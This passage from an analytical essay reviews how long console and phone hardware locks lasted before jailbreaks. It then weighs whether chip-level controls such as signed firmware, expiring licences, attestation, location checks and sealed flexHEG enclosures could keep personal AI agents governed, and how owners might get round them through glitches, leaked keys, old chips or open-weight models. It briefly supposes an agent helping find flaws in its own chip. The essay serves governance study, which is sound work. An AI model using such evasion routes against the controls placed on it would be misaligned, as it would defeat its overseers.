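A tool for current firmware takes much longer to appear. By month 16 hackers had published one for the first Xbox, the Switch, the Wii and the Switch 2, which leaves the estimated share of consoles without one at 60%. That share falls to 50% at month 45 with the PlayStation 3 and to 40% at month 69 with the Xbox 360. It stays there because nobody is known to have released such a tool for any of the other four. The median is therefore 45 months instead of 16.

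The PlayStation 4 is the least certain entry because it has had many jailbreaks, and one of them may have briefly worked on what was then the newest firmware. If that happened after month 45, the median would not change.

A bigger problem is that Kaplan–Meier treats a break as permanent, but locks can recover. Hajhamid announced the Switch 2 jailbreak on 22 October 2026, and Doolan reports that Nintendo's update 19 days later, on 10 November, apparently blocked it on consoles with the newest firmware. An update can't fix the flaw in early Switch consoles because it is in the boot ROM. The two consoles therefore have nearly the same survival time, even though the first Switch's jailbreak is far more lasting.

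### Does better engineering explain it?

The slides *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) compare four consoles on fourteen security features, such as a chain of trust, a hypervisor and a separate key for each console. The first Xbox has four of these features and was publicly broken after 6 months. The Wii has eight and was broken after 13 months. The Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 have nine each and were broken after 13 and 38 months. The console with the fewest features was broken fastest, as Steil's theory predicts, but the PlayStation 3 lasted almost three times as long as the Xbox 360 with the same number of features.

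Counting features is a crude test, because some matter much more than others and some don't work. For example, the hackers found that the PlayStation 3 encrypted every part of its hard drive in the same way, so an owner could copy any encrypted part over a movie file and the console would decrypt it while reading the movie.

The stricter measure reverses the order of these two consoles, with the Xbox 360 lasting 69 months and the PlayStation 3 lasting 45. Of the four consoles, only the Xbox 360 encrypted its working memory and had anti-rollback fuses. Those features did not prevent the 2006 hypervisor flaw, but they made it hard for owners to use the flaw after Microsoft fixed it. Engineering may therefore affect how many owners benefit from the first break more than when that break happens.

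The Wii U, which Nintendo released in 2012, is also evidence against a simple link between a lock's design and how long it lasts. It had stronger start-up checks than the Wii, but *Console Hacking 2013*, from the Chaos Communication Congress, describes how the group fail0verflow broke it in less than 31 days. Some of the group's members had spent years hacking the Wii and knew how Nintendo built its consoles.

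### Linux, piracy and legal outlets

Three of the ten consoles gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own software. The PlayStation 3 allowed Linux until Sony dropped it from new models in September 2009 and from existing consoles in April 2010. The Xbox One and the Xbox Series X and S have a developer mode. These three also went longest without a public break. If having a legal way to run their own software made no difference, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of these three lasting longest.

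That looks like strong support for Steil, and the hackers' own accounts agree with him. A member of fail0verflow wrote on Slashdot (2010) that nobody who knew what they were doing had cared about breaking the PlayStation 3, because they were happy with Linux. At the congress, the group added that some Linux users had found a way to use the console's 3D graphics, which Sony had put off limits. Sony blocked the method with an update, but still nobody attacked the console's main security. Serious work on breaking it began after Sony released the slim model without Linux.

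Some commenters on Steil's post disagreed, pointing out that Hotz broke into the hypervisor before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles. Steil replied that the slim model already lacked Linux by then. If we count from the slim model's release, the PlayStation 3 lasted only about four months, and the median for all ten falls from 16 months to 13. But counting from that date assumes that nobody had been trying to break in earlier, which is the point in dispute.

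The Xbox One is a better test because it came out after Steil had made the argument, but it supports the argument only partly. Microsoft opened developer mode only in 2016, more than two years after the console's launch. The locks on all seven consoles that never had a legal outlet were broken within 25 months, so the Xbox One's lock had already held longer than any of theirs before developer mode existed. Something else protected it in those years, perhaps the hardware or the fact that most of its games were available on PC.

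Giving hobbyists a legal way to run their own code also explains less of the spread on the stricter measure, which is whether a public tool works on current firmware. Four consoles have no known tool of this kind, and two of them, the PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5, offer hobbyists nothing like developer mode.

Steil also claimed that hackers broke these systems to run homebrew or Linux, and that piracy was only a side effect. This claim annoyed commenters most. One asked who would spend thousands of dollars developing a hack to sell $150 modchips to hobbyists. The same commenter admitted writing a hack for piracy and adding features to block copied games only as legal cover. Others pointed to the Xbox 360's altered disc drive, which came before any homebrew on that console and only ran copied games.

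Domke, who had worked on the Xbox 360 hypervisor flaw, answered that people with no interest in money usually make the first break and sellers exploit it afterwards. Domke argued that nobody would fund such work in advance because its success is too uncertain, but accepted that the disc drive might deserve its own row in the table. fail0verflow's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)* makes the same claim as Steil, that hackers first broke every console after the PlayStation 2 for homebrew, but it too leaves out disc-drive hacks. Those hacks were the most clearly about piracy, so it isn't surprising that homebrew explains most of the rest.

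The two sides were partly talking about different people. The few who find the first flaw may want Linux, while most of those who later use it want free games. fail0verflow complained that homebrew for the PlayStation 3 was "basically nonexistent" and that people only cared about piracy. Homebrew had done better on the Wii, where about a million people had used the group's Homebrew Channel by late 2010, a little over 1% of the consoles sold.

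### How many people were trying?

Nobody has counted how many people attacked each console, and sales are a poor substitute. The Wii sold 73 million units in its first four years and lasted 13 months before its first public break. The Wii U sold much more slowly, but fail0verflow broke most of its security in about a month.

Over the following months, fail0verflow gave about 31 trusted people access to its work, but none of them began building a homebrew system. The group lost interest too. Hobbyists could by then buy an open computer, the Raspberry Pi, for $25, and one member mentioned having a full-time job and less time for all-night sessions. fail0verflow therefore kept its main exploit private. Hackers had broken the Wii U's locks within a month, but its owners remained locked in for the time being because too few people were interested in developing homebrew for it.

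So many people were looking for flaws in the Switch that secrecy became pointless. The group fail0verflow says in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that several people had found the boot ROM flaw independently because it was so obvious. The group preferred not to help pirates, but expected someone else to publish the flaw anyway, possibly a company selling modchips for piracy. When more people search, it is more likely that at least one of them will publish, even if most would rather not.

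fail0verflow suspected in 2013 that homebrew on closed consoles had lost its appeal. That was at least premature. TweakTown's *A jailbroken PS5 can now run original Xbox games* (2026) describes hobbyists using a PlayStation 5 to play games made for a rival's console of 2001.

### Why ten consoles can't settle it

Ten consoles are too few to separate the four explanations: strong engineering, a strong motive, many people trying, and a legal outlet. Even if each is a simple yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, so at least six have no console. The Xbox One and the Series X and S have strong engineering, a legal outlet and games that people can play elsewhere, so their locks should last under every explanation. The most useful combinations are missing. Nobody has sold a weak console with a generous legal outlet for ten years, or a console as strong as the Xbox One that millions of people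 urgently wanted to open.

The PlayStation 5 comes closest to that last case. It has a hypervisor, a large audience and no legal outlet. Its first public break came after 22 months, sooner than the PlayStation 4's, but owners who keep it updated have been locked in for six years.

The ten cases aren't independent either. The PlayStation 4 and 5 share much of their kernel code, and Hajhamid used knowledge of the first Switch to break the second. Several cases also involve the same few people. fail0verflow or its members worked on the Wii, PlayStation 3, PlayStation 4 and Switch. According to bunniestudios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, at least part of the team that published the Xbox 360 hypervisor flaw came from the trio of Domke, Steil and Huang. Steil and Huang had already helped break the first Xbox. These people can't attack everything at once, and Steil thinks the GameCube lasted twelve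 months despite its weak security because hackers were busy with the Xbox.

Choosing famous consoles also biases the result, in both directions. Adding the Wii U, the GameCube and two handhelds from Steil's table (the Nintendo DS and Sony's PSP) to the ten would lower the median from 16 months to 13. But a list of popular devices leaves out locks that lasted because nobody cared about the product, since those rarely make the news. For a lock on an obscure product, 16 months is probably too low an estimate.

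Comparing versions of the same product isolates the effect of engineering better, because the owners want much the same things. The iPhone 13, the later Xbox One models and the revised Switch have all been harder to jailbreak than earlier versions with older chips. This is stronger evidence that engineering matters than anything in the table of ten consoles, though we can't use it to estimate how many extra months a better chip adds.

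## What would chip-level control of a personal AI agent involve?

Chip-level control is the ability, built into a chip, to limit, monitor or disable the AI agent that runs on it. The main proposals for such controls aim to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China, or to let governments check what happens in each other's large data centres, so applying them to an individual's personal agent is an extrapolation. The closest thing a chip maker has tried on consumers is probably the limit Nvidia put on its gaming graphics cards in 2021 to make them worse at mining cryptocurrency.

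### Three places an agent can run

If an agent runs on its supplier's servers, the user's phone only displays what the agent sends back. The supplier can use ordinary software to limit the agent, read its records or close the account, so it doesn't need a special chip. Jailbreaking the phone wouldn't give the user control of the agent.

A user can also run an agent on rented data-centre chips, perhaps with an open-weight model. The user chooses the software but has no physical access to the hardware, so they can look for software flaws over the network but can't glitch the processor or swap a component. The company that runs the data centre could do both, and the proposals are mostly meant to guard against that company (or its government) rather than its customers.

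In the third case, the agent runs on a device that its owner holds, such as a phone, a PC with a good graphics card, or a box sold to run agents. Only this case gives the owner the physical access that console and iPhone jailbreakers have had.

An agent can also be split between a small model at home and a server that handles difficult tasks. A jailbreak would then give the owner control of only the part at home, much as a jailbroken console still can't be used to play online after a ban.

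### How the controls would work

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. The research institute RAND published a similar proposal the same year under the name "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms".

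CNAS argues that much of the technology already exists, and gives the iPhone as an example of a device whose chips keep out unauthorized apps. The iPhone is an odd example, because many owners had installed such apps anyway. But CNAS also says that commercial versions of these features usually don't defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The first mechanism is signed firmware, which works as it does on a console, except that the module would also require the firmware to be up to date. When the maker fixed a flaw, owners would have to install the fix. This matters because most PlayStation 5 jailbreaks have depended on owners being able to refuse updates and keep using the console.

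An expiring licence goes further. Each chip has its own identity, and a server run by the manufacturer or a regulator signs a message permitting that chip to run until a certain date. The chip checks the signature and stops working after that date unless it has received a new licence. Nobody has to send a shutdown signal, so the owner cannot keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the internet.

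The chip needs either a clock that the owner can't stop or a counter that measures calculations instead of days. If licences last three months and the server stops renewing one, the chip keeps working for up to three months, or about six weeks on average. Daily licences would cut that to a day at most, but a two-day server fault would disable every honest owner's agent.

Attestation lets the server check what the chip is running. Nvidia already uses it in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, a small program on the customer's machine requests measurements of firmware and settings from the graphics processor (GPU). The GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia can verify, and the program sends them to an Nvidia server. The server compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs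 daily or on demand.

A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not what an AI model running on it is doing. To monitor an agent, the chip would also have to measure the model and the software around it, and someone would have to keep a list of approved versions.

Location checks depend on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 3 milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer unless someone copies the chip's signing key to another device.

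Real networks add delays that limit how accurate such checks can be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, and would usually identify the city a personal agent is in, but not the house.

The last mechanism limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could verify how a cluster is set up and, where regulations allow, cap the number of connected chips. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a cap would hinder that training. It would have almost no effect on a personal agent that runs on one chip.

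| Mechanism | What the chip needs | What the server does | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | a signature check and a memory of the newest version | supplies updates | install them |
| Expiring licence | its own identity and a secure clock or counter | renews the licence or refuses | renew in time |
| Attestation | a secret signing key and a record of what it has loaded | compares the record with approved values | run the reporting software |
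| Location check | a secret signing key and a fast reply | times the reply | keep the chip online |
| Connection limit | a maximum number of partner chips | nothing, if the limit is fixed | nothing |

### The sealed box

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that nobody could bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently destroying the device. None of the consoles or phones that hackers have broken met that standard.

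*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how chip-level control would work. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass. An enclosure surrounds both processors and all the memory, so there is no exposed connection like the one Andrew Huang tapped on the first Xbox. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

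Self-destruction would make repeated glitching expensive. On a console that survives each failed attempt, trying again takes only time. If each failure destroys the device, an owner whose glitch works 1% of the time needs 100 devices on average, which would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $1,000 each. This assumes that the enclosure detects every attempt. An attacker who exploited a software flaw would avoid the problem, because they wouldn't have to touch the enclosure.

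The guarantee processor would also have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or it would block the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues leave open who decides what that firmware enforces, considering options from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree on each change. The same hardware could therefore protect an owner's privacy or restrict what the owner does, depending on who sets the rules.

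One of their proposed uses, controlled deployment, is close to the case of a personal agent. A developer could release an encrypted model that runs only on approved devices and only with its safeguards on. The user could run the model in private but couldn't copy it or remove the safeguards. This lock protects the developer's model but need not stop the owner from running a different one. It would be much milder control than a chip that blocks every model the chipmaker hasn't approved.

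FlexHEGs were still conceptual in 2025, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which recommends developing simpler mechanisms alongside them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several ways to build them, including new circuits in the AI chip, retrofitted hardware, and firmware changes alone. Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

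Firmware alone is the quickest option, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a sophisticated attacker could physically target a single point of failure. Attackers broke the Xbox 360 this way, by glitching a single comparison. The paper instead proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which would independently check that the chip had current permission to run. Glitching all of them at once should be close to impossible. But if they all trusted the same signing key, a leak like the PlayStation 3's would let an attacker forge permission that every block would accept.

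### Data centres first

All of this is easier in a data centre than in a home. CNAS suggests starting with tamper-evident chips, on which tampering leaves permanent marks, and working towards tamper-proof ones. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Tamper-evident chips are enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Inspectors can visit a few hundred data centres but not millions of homes, so a control on home devices would need tamper-proof chips, which are harder to make, from the start.

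CNAS says that the mechanisms should mainly apply to data-centre chips. It says some limited ones might be useful on consumer graphics cards if the United States ever restricts exports of those too, but it would prefer that chip makers design consumer and data-centre products to be more distinct. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI, and the minimal rule they discuss for small-scale uses is a maximum cluster size. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the most distinctive advantages of flexHEGs in agreements between countries.

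These researchers also expect chips to be harder to control outside data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political challenges. Petrie and colleagues, discussing drones, add that it is difficult to make sure nobody swaps the controlled chip for an uncontrolled one. An agent's owner might do the same with a shop-bought graphics card. A console's games work only on that console, whereas an open-weight model will run on any chip with enough memory and speed.

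### The law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

No American law required such mechanisms in early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control classes and would require exporters to report credible evidence of tampering or diversion.

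A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Periodic inspections at the customer's site or regular location signals would count, so the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The department would choose which mechanism to require. Rehman objects that inspections at predictable times give smugglers a chance to move chips first. The quoted text doesn't apply to a chip that an American buys and keeps at home.

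On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

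In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said the company's own representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing.

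Nvidia has since shown that at least a simple version is feasible. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

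Nvidia's software reports on chips but can't change their settings or switch them off. It doesn't support gaming cards, and its attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest data-centre designs. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, but a year later one group of customers no longer had that choice.

Nvidia had argued against going further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, which says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and warns that hackers could take over any such control. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

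Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected security risks in its chips. But Nvidia's point about concentrated power also applies to expiring licences, because whoever controls the licence server, legitimately or not, can eventually stop every chip that depends on it.

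In its statement, Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that some customers have to run it, although they know about it and can read the code for the part that runs on their own machines.

### The mining limiter

Four years before that statement, Nvidia had built a control into chips it sold to consumers. People were buying up its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which the cards could do quickly and profitably, and Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that the software driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The card went on sale a week later, and Nvidia offered miners a separate product.

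*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports Nvidia's claim that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked each other in a "secure handshake". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told the press that the limit did not depend on the driver alone.

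About two weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally undid much of the limiter by releasing a test driver, 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Notebookcheck reports mining speeds of 25 million hashes a second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million with the new driver. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature, and that miners could keep using it indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

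The mistake had limited effect because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked. Smith estimates that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day. At the official price of $329, it would have paid for itself in 66 days, though few buyers could find one at that price.

A licence that needed regular renewal would have limited the damage, because the cards would have stopped accepting the faulty driver within weeks or months. But every gamer would have needed Nvidia's permission, each time the licence came up for renewal, to keep using their card.

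That May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would be labelled on the box. Cards that people already owned kept their full speed. A console's hardware revision also leaves existing units unchanged, but the benefits are reversed.

Miners then got around the limiter in stages. The mining program NBMiner restored about 70% of the speed. Other miners used the card fully by mining a second currency alongside Ethereum. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). This was a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060's launch. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports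 117 million hashes a second on an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85–88 million using earlier methods. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement, and some supposed unlocking tools turned out to be malware.

Nvidia had strengthened the limiter on cards released in 2022, but NiceHash soon got those cards to 90% of their full mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. In October 2022 Nvidia itself removed the limiter in driver 522.25, without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp suspected in *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) that Nvidia wanted to clear old stock. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer confirmed the change in a test but doubted that motive, because Ethereum had stopped using mining the month before and mining was no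 longer profitable.

So the limiter partly worked for most of the time Nvidia needed it. The full bypass came only about four months before Ethereum mining ended, even though owners had a strong motive and a company was willing to write the software for them. It's hard to say how many more cards reached gamers as a result.

Limiting mining was also easier than controlling AI agents would be. The limiter had to detect only one particular calculation, and it still missed miners who added a second currency. A personal agent uses much the same arithmetic as a program that transcribes speech or sharpens a game's graphics, so a chip that identified agents by their calculations would often slow down the wrong program. A maker would probably find it easier to approve or refuse whole models before they run, as a console does with games.

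## Does the record predict that owners will free their AI agents?

The case for expecting owners to free their AI agents comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hackers break the hardware locks on consumer devices.
2. AI chips that people keep at home would have similar locks.
3. Once someone has broken a lock, other owners can copy the break cheaply.
4. Therefore, owners will free their agents.

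The prediction that owners will free their AI agents also assumes that owners will bother to use a jailbreak and that a freed agent will still be worth having. Neither assumption is safe, because most phones stayed locked even when jailbreaking was easy, and jailbroken consoles often lost access to online services.

### One precedent, two readings

Supporters of chip controls cite phones as proof that such locks work. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that most modern phones have chip features that let them install only approved system software, and argues that similar features in AI chips would be very useful. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which offers $2 million to $10 million for research, cites the iPhone and Nvidia's mining limiter.

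Consoles also serve as a warning. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) called that console the latest example of a problem he and Adam Shostack wrote about in 1999, the difficulty of giving people devices that contain secrets. NVIDIA rejects the phone comparison for a different reason, arguing that users control features like remote wipe.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the iPhone's Secure Enclave "highly reliable". Even the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of chip controls, agrees that it has largely held up. But it mainly protects the owner's passcode and data, and jailbreakers mostly didn't need to break it. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of how well a chip can stop its own owner from running something.

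The premise that hackers break consumer locks is also weaker than it sounds. Half of the ten consoles had a public break within 16 months, but the owner of a locked agent needs a tool that works on current firmware. Such a tool typically took 45 months, and four of the ten consoles have apparently never had one.

### How similar would the locks be?

Nobody has built the locks in question. *Can hardware save us from software* argues that hardware controls for AI aren't ready to deploy and that progress seems to have stalled because the work is expensive and brings in little revenue. American law isn't about to require them in home devices either. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act explicitly excluded consumer hardware and avoided suggesting mandatory kill switches.

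If makers did build such locks, they might make them stronger than a console's. *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) explains that designers often ignore attacks on the inside of a chip, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One, because these attacks cost more than the attacker would gain. A designer who expects a hostile government to attack the chip can't ignore them.

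*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that controls on AI chips may need to be unusually reliable, since evading them could bring large economic or military advantages. But it isn't clear that spending more would make them that reliable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. It also says AI chips are hard to seal because they need a lot of cooling and very fast connections to other chips. A home agent that runs on one chip wouldn't need those connections, but the chip would still need cooling.

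The biggest difference might be the forced updates that CNAS proposes. They would make a jailbreak for old firmware useless to almost everyone. The Switch 2 jailbreak did work on current firmware, but after about three weeks a forced update would have fixed the most important flaw it used.

Forced updates would not have kept the first Switch locked, because owners who controlled the boot ROM could have replaced the code that enforced them. A chip with expiring licences could fail in the same way. Requiring updates therefore makes most of the record irrelevant, except for the boot ROM flaws and the glitches, which updates never fixed.

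### What a copy costs

Whether other owners can copy a break cheaply depends on two costs. Suppose that finding the flaw costs *F*, that *N* owners use it, and that applying it to one device costs *c*. Then

cost per owner = *F*/*N* + *c*

The cost of research is almost irrelevant when a chip is widely sold, because it is spread across many owners. To use invented numbers, if the research costs $1 million and a million owners benefit, it adds only $1 to each owner's cost. If a published program does the rest, the total is about $1. If each owner also has to pay a shop $100 to install a modchip, the total is $101. If each chip needs its own laboratory work at $10,000, the total is $10,001 and hardly anyone will pay it.

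Rohlf likewise concludes that designers should build locks that make the attacker's work grow with the number of chips, for example by requiring a different secret key to be extracted from each one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers instead of asking whether a chip is simply "tamper-proof". It predicts that physical attacks will become realistic only for better-equipped attackers, while the rest look for mistakes in the software and its rules. Almost all people who own an agent at home would be in the less-equipped group, and they would depend on someone else publishing a software method, which the maker could then block.

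The best flaw for an owner is cheap to use and impossible to patch, like the Switch's boot ROM flaw or checkm8 on the iPhone. The premise about copying is true of such flaws, but no one can know whether a future AI chip would have one.

### Would more people try?

A useful agent could be worth far more than free games, so more people might try to break its lock. Rohlf predicts that anyone who wants to get past an AI chip's controls will invest significantly more than iPhone jailbreakers did. But Rohlf was thinking mainly of China evading export controls, and a government's motive differs from an owner's.

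To an owner, a jailbreak is worth the difference in value between a freed agent and a locked one. Suppose a locked agent is worth $5,000 a year to its owner and a freed one $5,200. The jailbreak is then worth $200 a year, about the price of three new games, even though the agent itself is worth much more. If the lock instead halved the agent's value, so that a freed agent was worth $10,000, the jailbreak would be worth $5,000 a year.

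An owner's motive to free an agent depends on what the controller uses the lock for. Few owners would mind a chip that stops agents from attacking computer networks, but nearly all would mind one that reported private conversations or made the agent favour its supplier's products. Sony and Microsoft seem to have benefited from letting hobbyists run their own software, and a controller who left ordinary uses alone might benefit in the same way.

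Higher stakes would also attract people who sell flaws instead of publishing them, as happened with the iPhone. More hackers would look for flaws, and perhaps more locks would be broken, but ordinary owners would not get many more tools.

AI would help attackers find flaws faster, but makers can use it too. AI also wouldn't reduce the cost of soldering something to every device.

Old chips may be the attackers' best advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips made before any such controls will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Unlike an old console, which can't play games made for its successor, an old AI chip can run any new model that fits in its memory. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) says that the price of running AI falls by 98% a year. Part of that drop presumably comes from more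 efficient models, which would make old chips more useful too. But old chips eventually wear out, and the newest models may not fit in their memory.

### What a freed agent would lose

**The best models may never be on the device.** Jailbreaking a device at home can't free an agent that runs on a server. But a somewhat older model may be good enough. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests. Someone who wants an agent to sort email can easily accept a year's lag, but someone whose agent has to negotiate against a newer one may not.

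**Services could refuse to deal with a freed agent.** A personal agent needs access to services such as email, banks and shops. If those services demanded attestation, a freed agent might lose access to them, as a banned console loses access to online games.

But a freed agent would probably keep more of its value than a banned console does, unless a law made banks and shops check that agents were approved. Sony runs both the lock and the network that its players want to use, while an agent deals with many companies, most of which gain nothing from the lock. A shop that turned away unapproved agents would lose sales. A freed agent could also write software or search its owner's files without an outside service.

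**A state can punish more severely than a console maker can.** *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on an American bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model throttled or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it presumably targets AI companies and not people with an agent at home. But a government could threaten owners too.

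A threat of punishment works only if the government can find the people who break the rule. An owner who has a one in a thousand chance of paying a $100,000 fine faces an expected cost of $100, about what some shops charged to modify an Xbox. The real deterrent would be larger, since many people would avoid even a small risk of ruin. Offenders would be easier to find if chips had to report regularly, because a chip that stopped reporting would stand out.

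Longview Philanthropy uses a classification from CNAS that divides adversaries into minimal, covert and overt. Minimal adversaries aren't looking for ways to break the rules, covert ones will break them only if they can avoid detection, and overt ones don't much care whether they're detected. Longview thinks hardware controls are most useful against covert adversaries and probably can't stop overt ones. Someone jailbreaking a phone at home has had little to fear from the law and so behaves like an overt adversary, though with far less money than the rival governments Longview has in mind. Harsh penalties would push many such owners into the covert group, which a chip that records tampering deters much more effectively.

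**The best-documented objection is that most owners never jailbroke anything.** Even around 2010, only about one iPhone owner in ten had done it. But many of the rest were content with what Apple allowed, and the number of jailbreaks jumped whenever an easy method came out. If a lock took away something most people wanted, their past indifference wouldn't be a good guide to what they would do.

### Routes that need no jailbreak

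Unlike a console owner, an agent's owner can avoid the lock by running an open-weight model on an ordinary graphics card. Rohlf says controls on chips give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power they need.

Closing that route would take much more than a lock. Astral Codex Ten discusses Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. It would stop big companies from releasing new open-weight models after 2030 but would not try to track down existing ones. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to double, Plan A might also have makers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. A chip that can't train a model might still run one, so owners could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

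Companies might stop releasing open-weight models for economic reasons anyway. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training a recent one at more than $100 million and raises the question of whether companies would still give models away if each cost $10 billion. Owners could still run old models, but these would fall further behind new ones every year.

This route is also open only to a minority. Astral Codex Ten says that foreign companies usually obey when the United States tells them to block American users, and that only technically skilled people get around such blocks. It adds that perhaps only those people could use open-weight models in the first place. That may change if somebody sells a device with the model already installed.

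The console record has no evidence about the role the agent itself could play. An owner could ask the agent to help find flaws in the chip it runs on, and its supplier could train it to refuse. Refusing wouldn't achieve much if the owner could ask a different AI, such as the open-weight model that Matt Suiche used against a Mac.

Jailbreaking a chip lets the owner choose what software it runs, but it doesn't change the agent's model. An agent trained to refuse certain requests would still refuse them, and the owner would have to replace it with another model. If the only available replacement were much worse, the owner would gain little from the jailbreak.

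### A rough estimate

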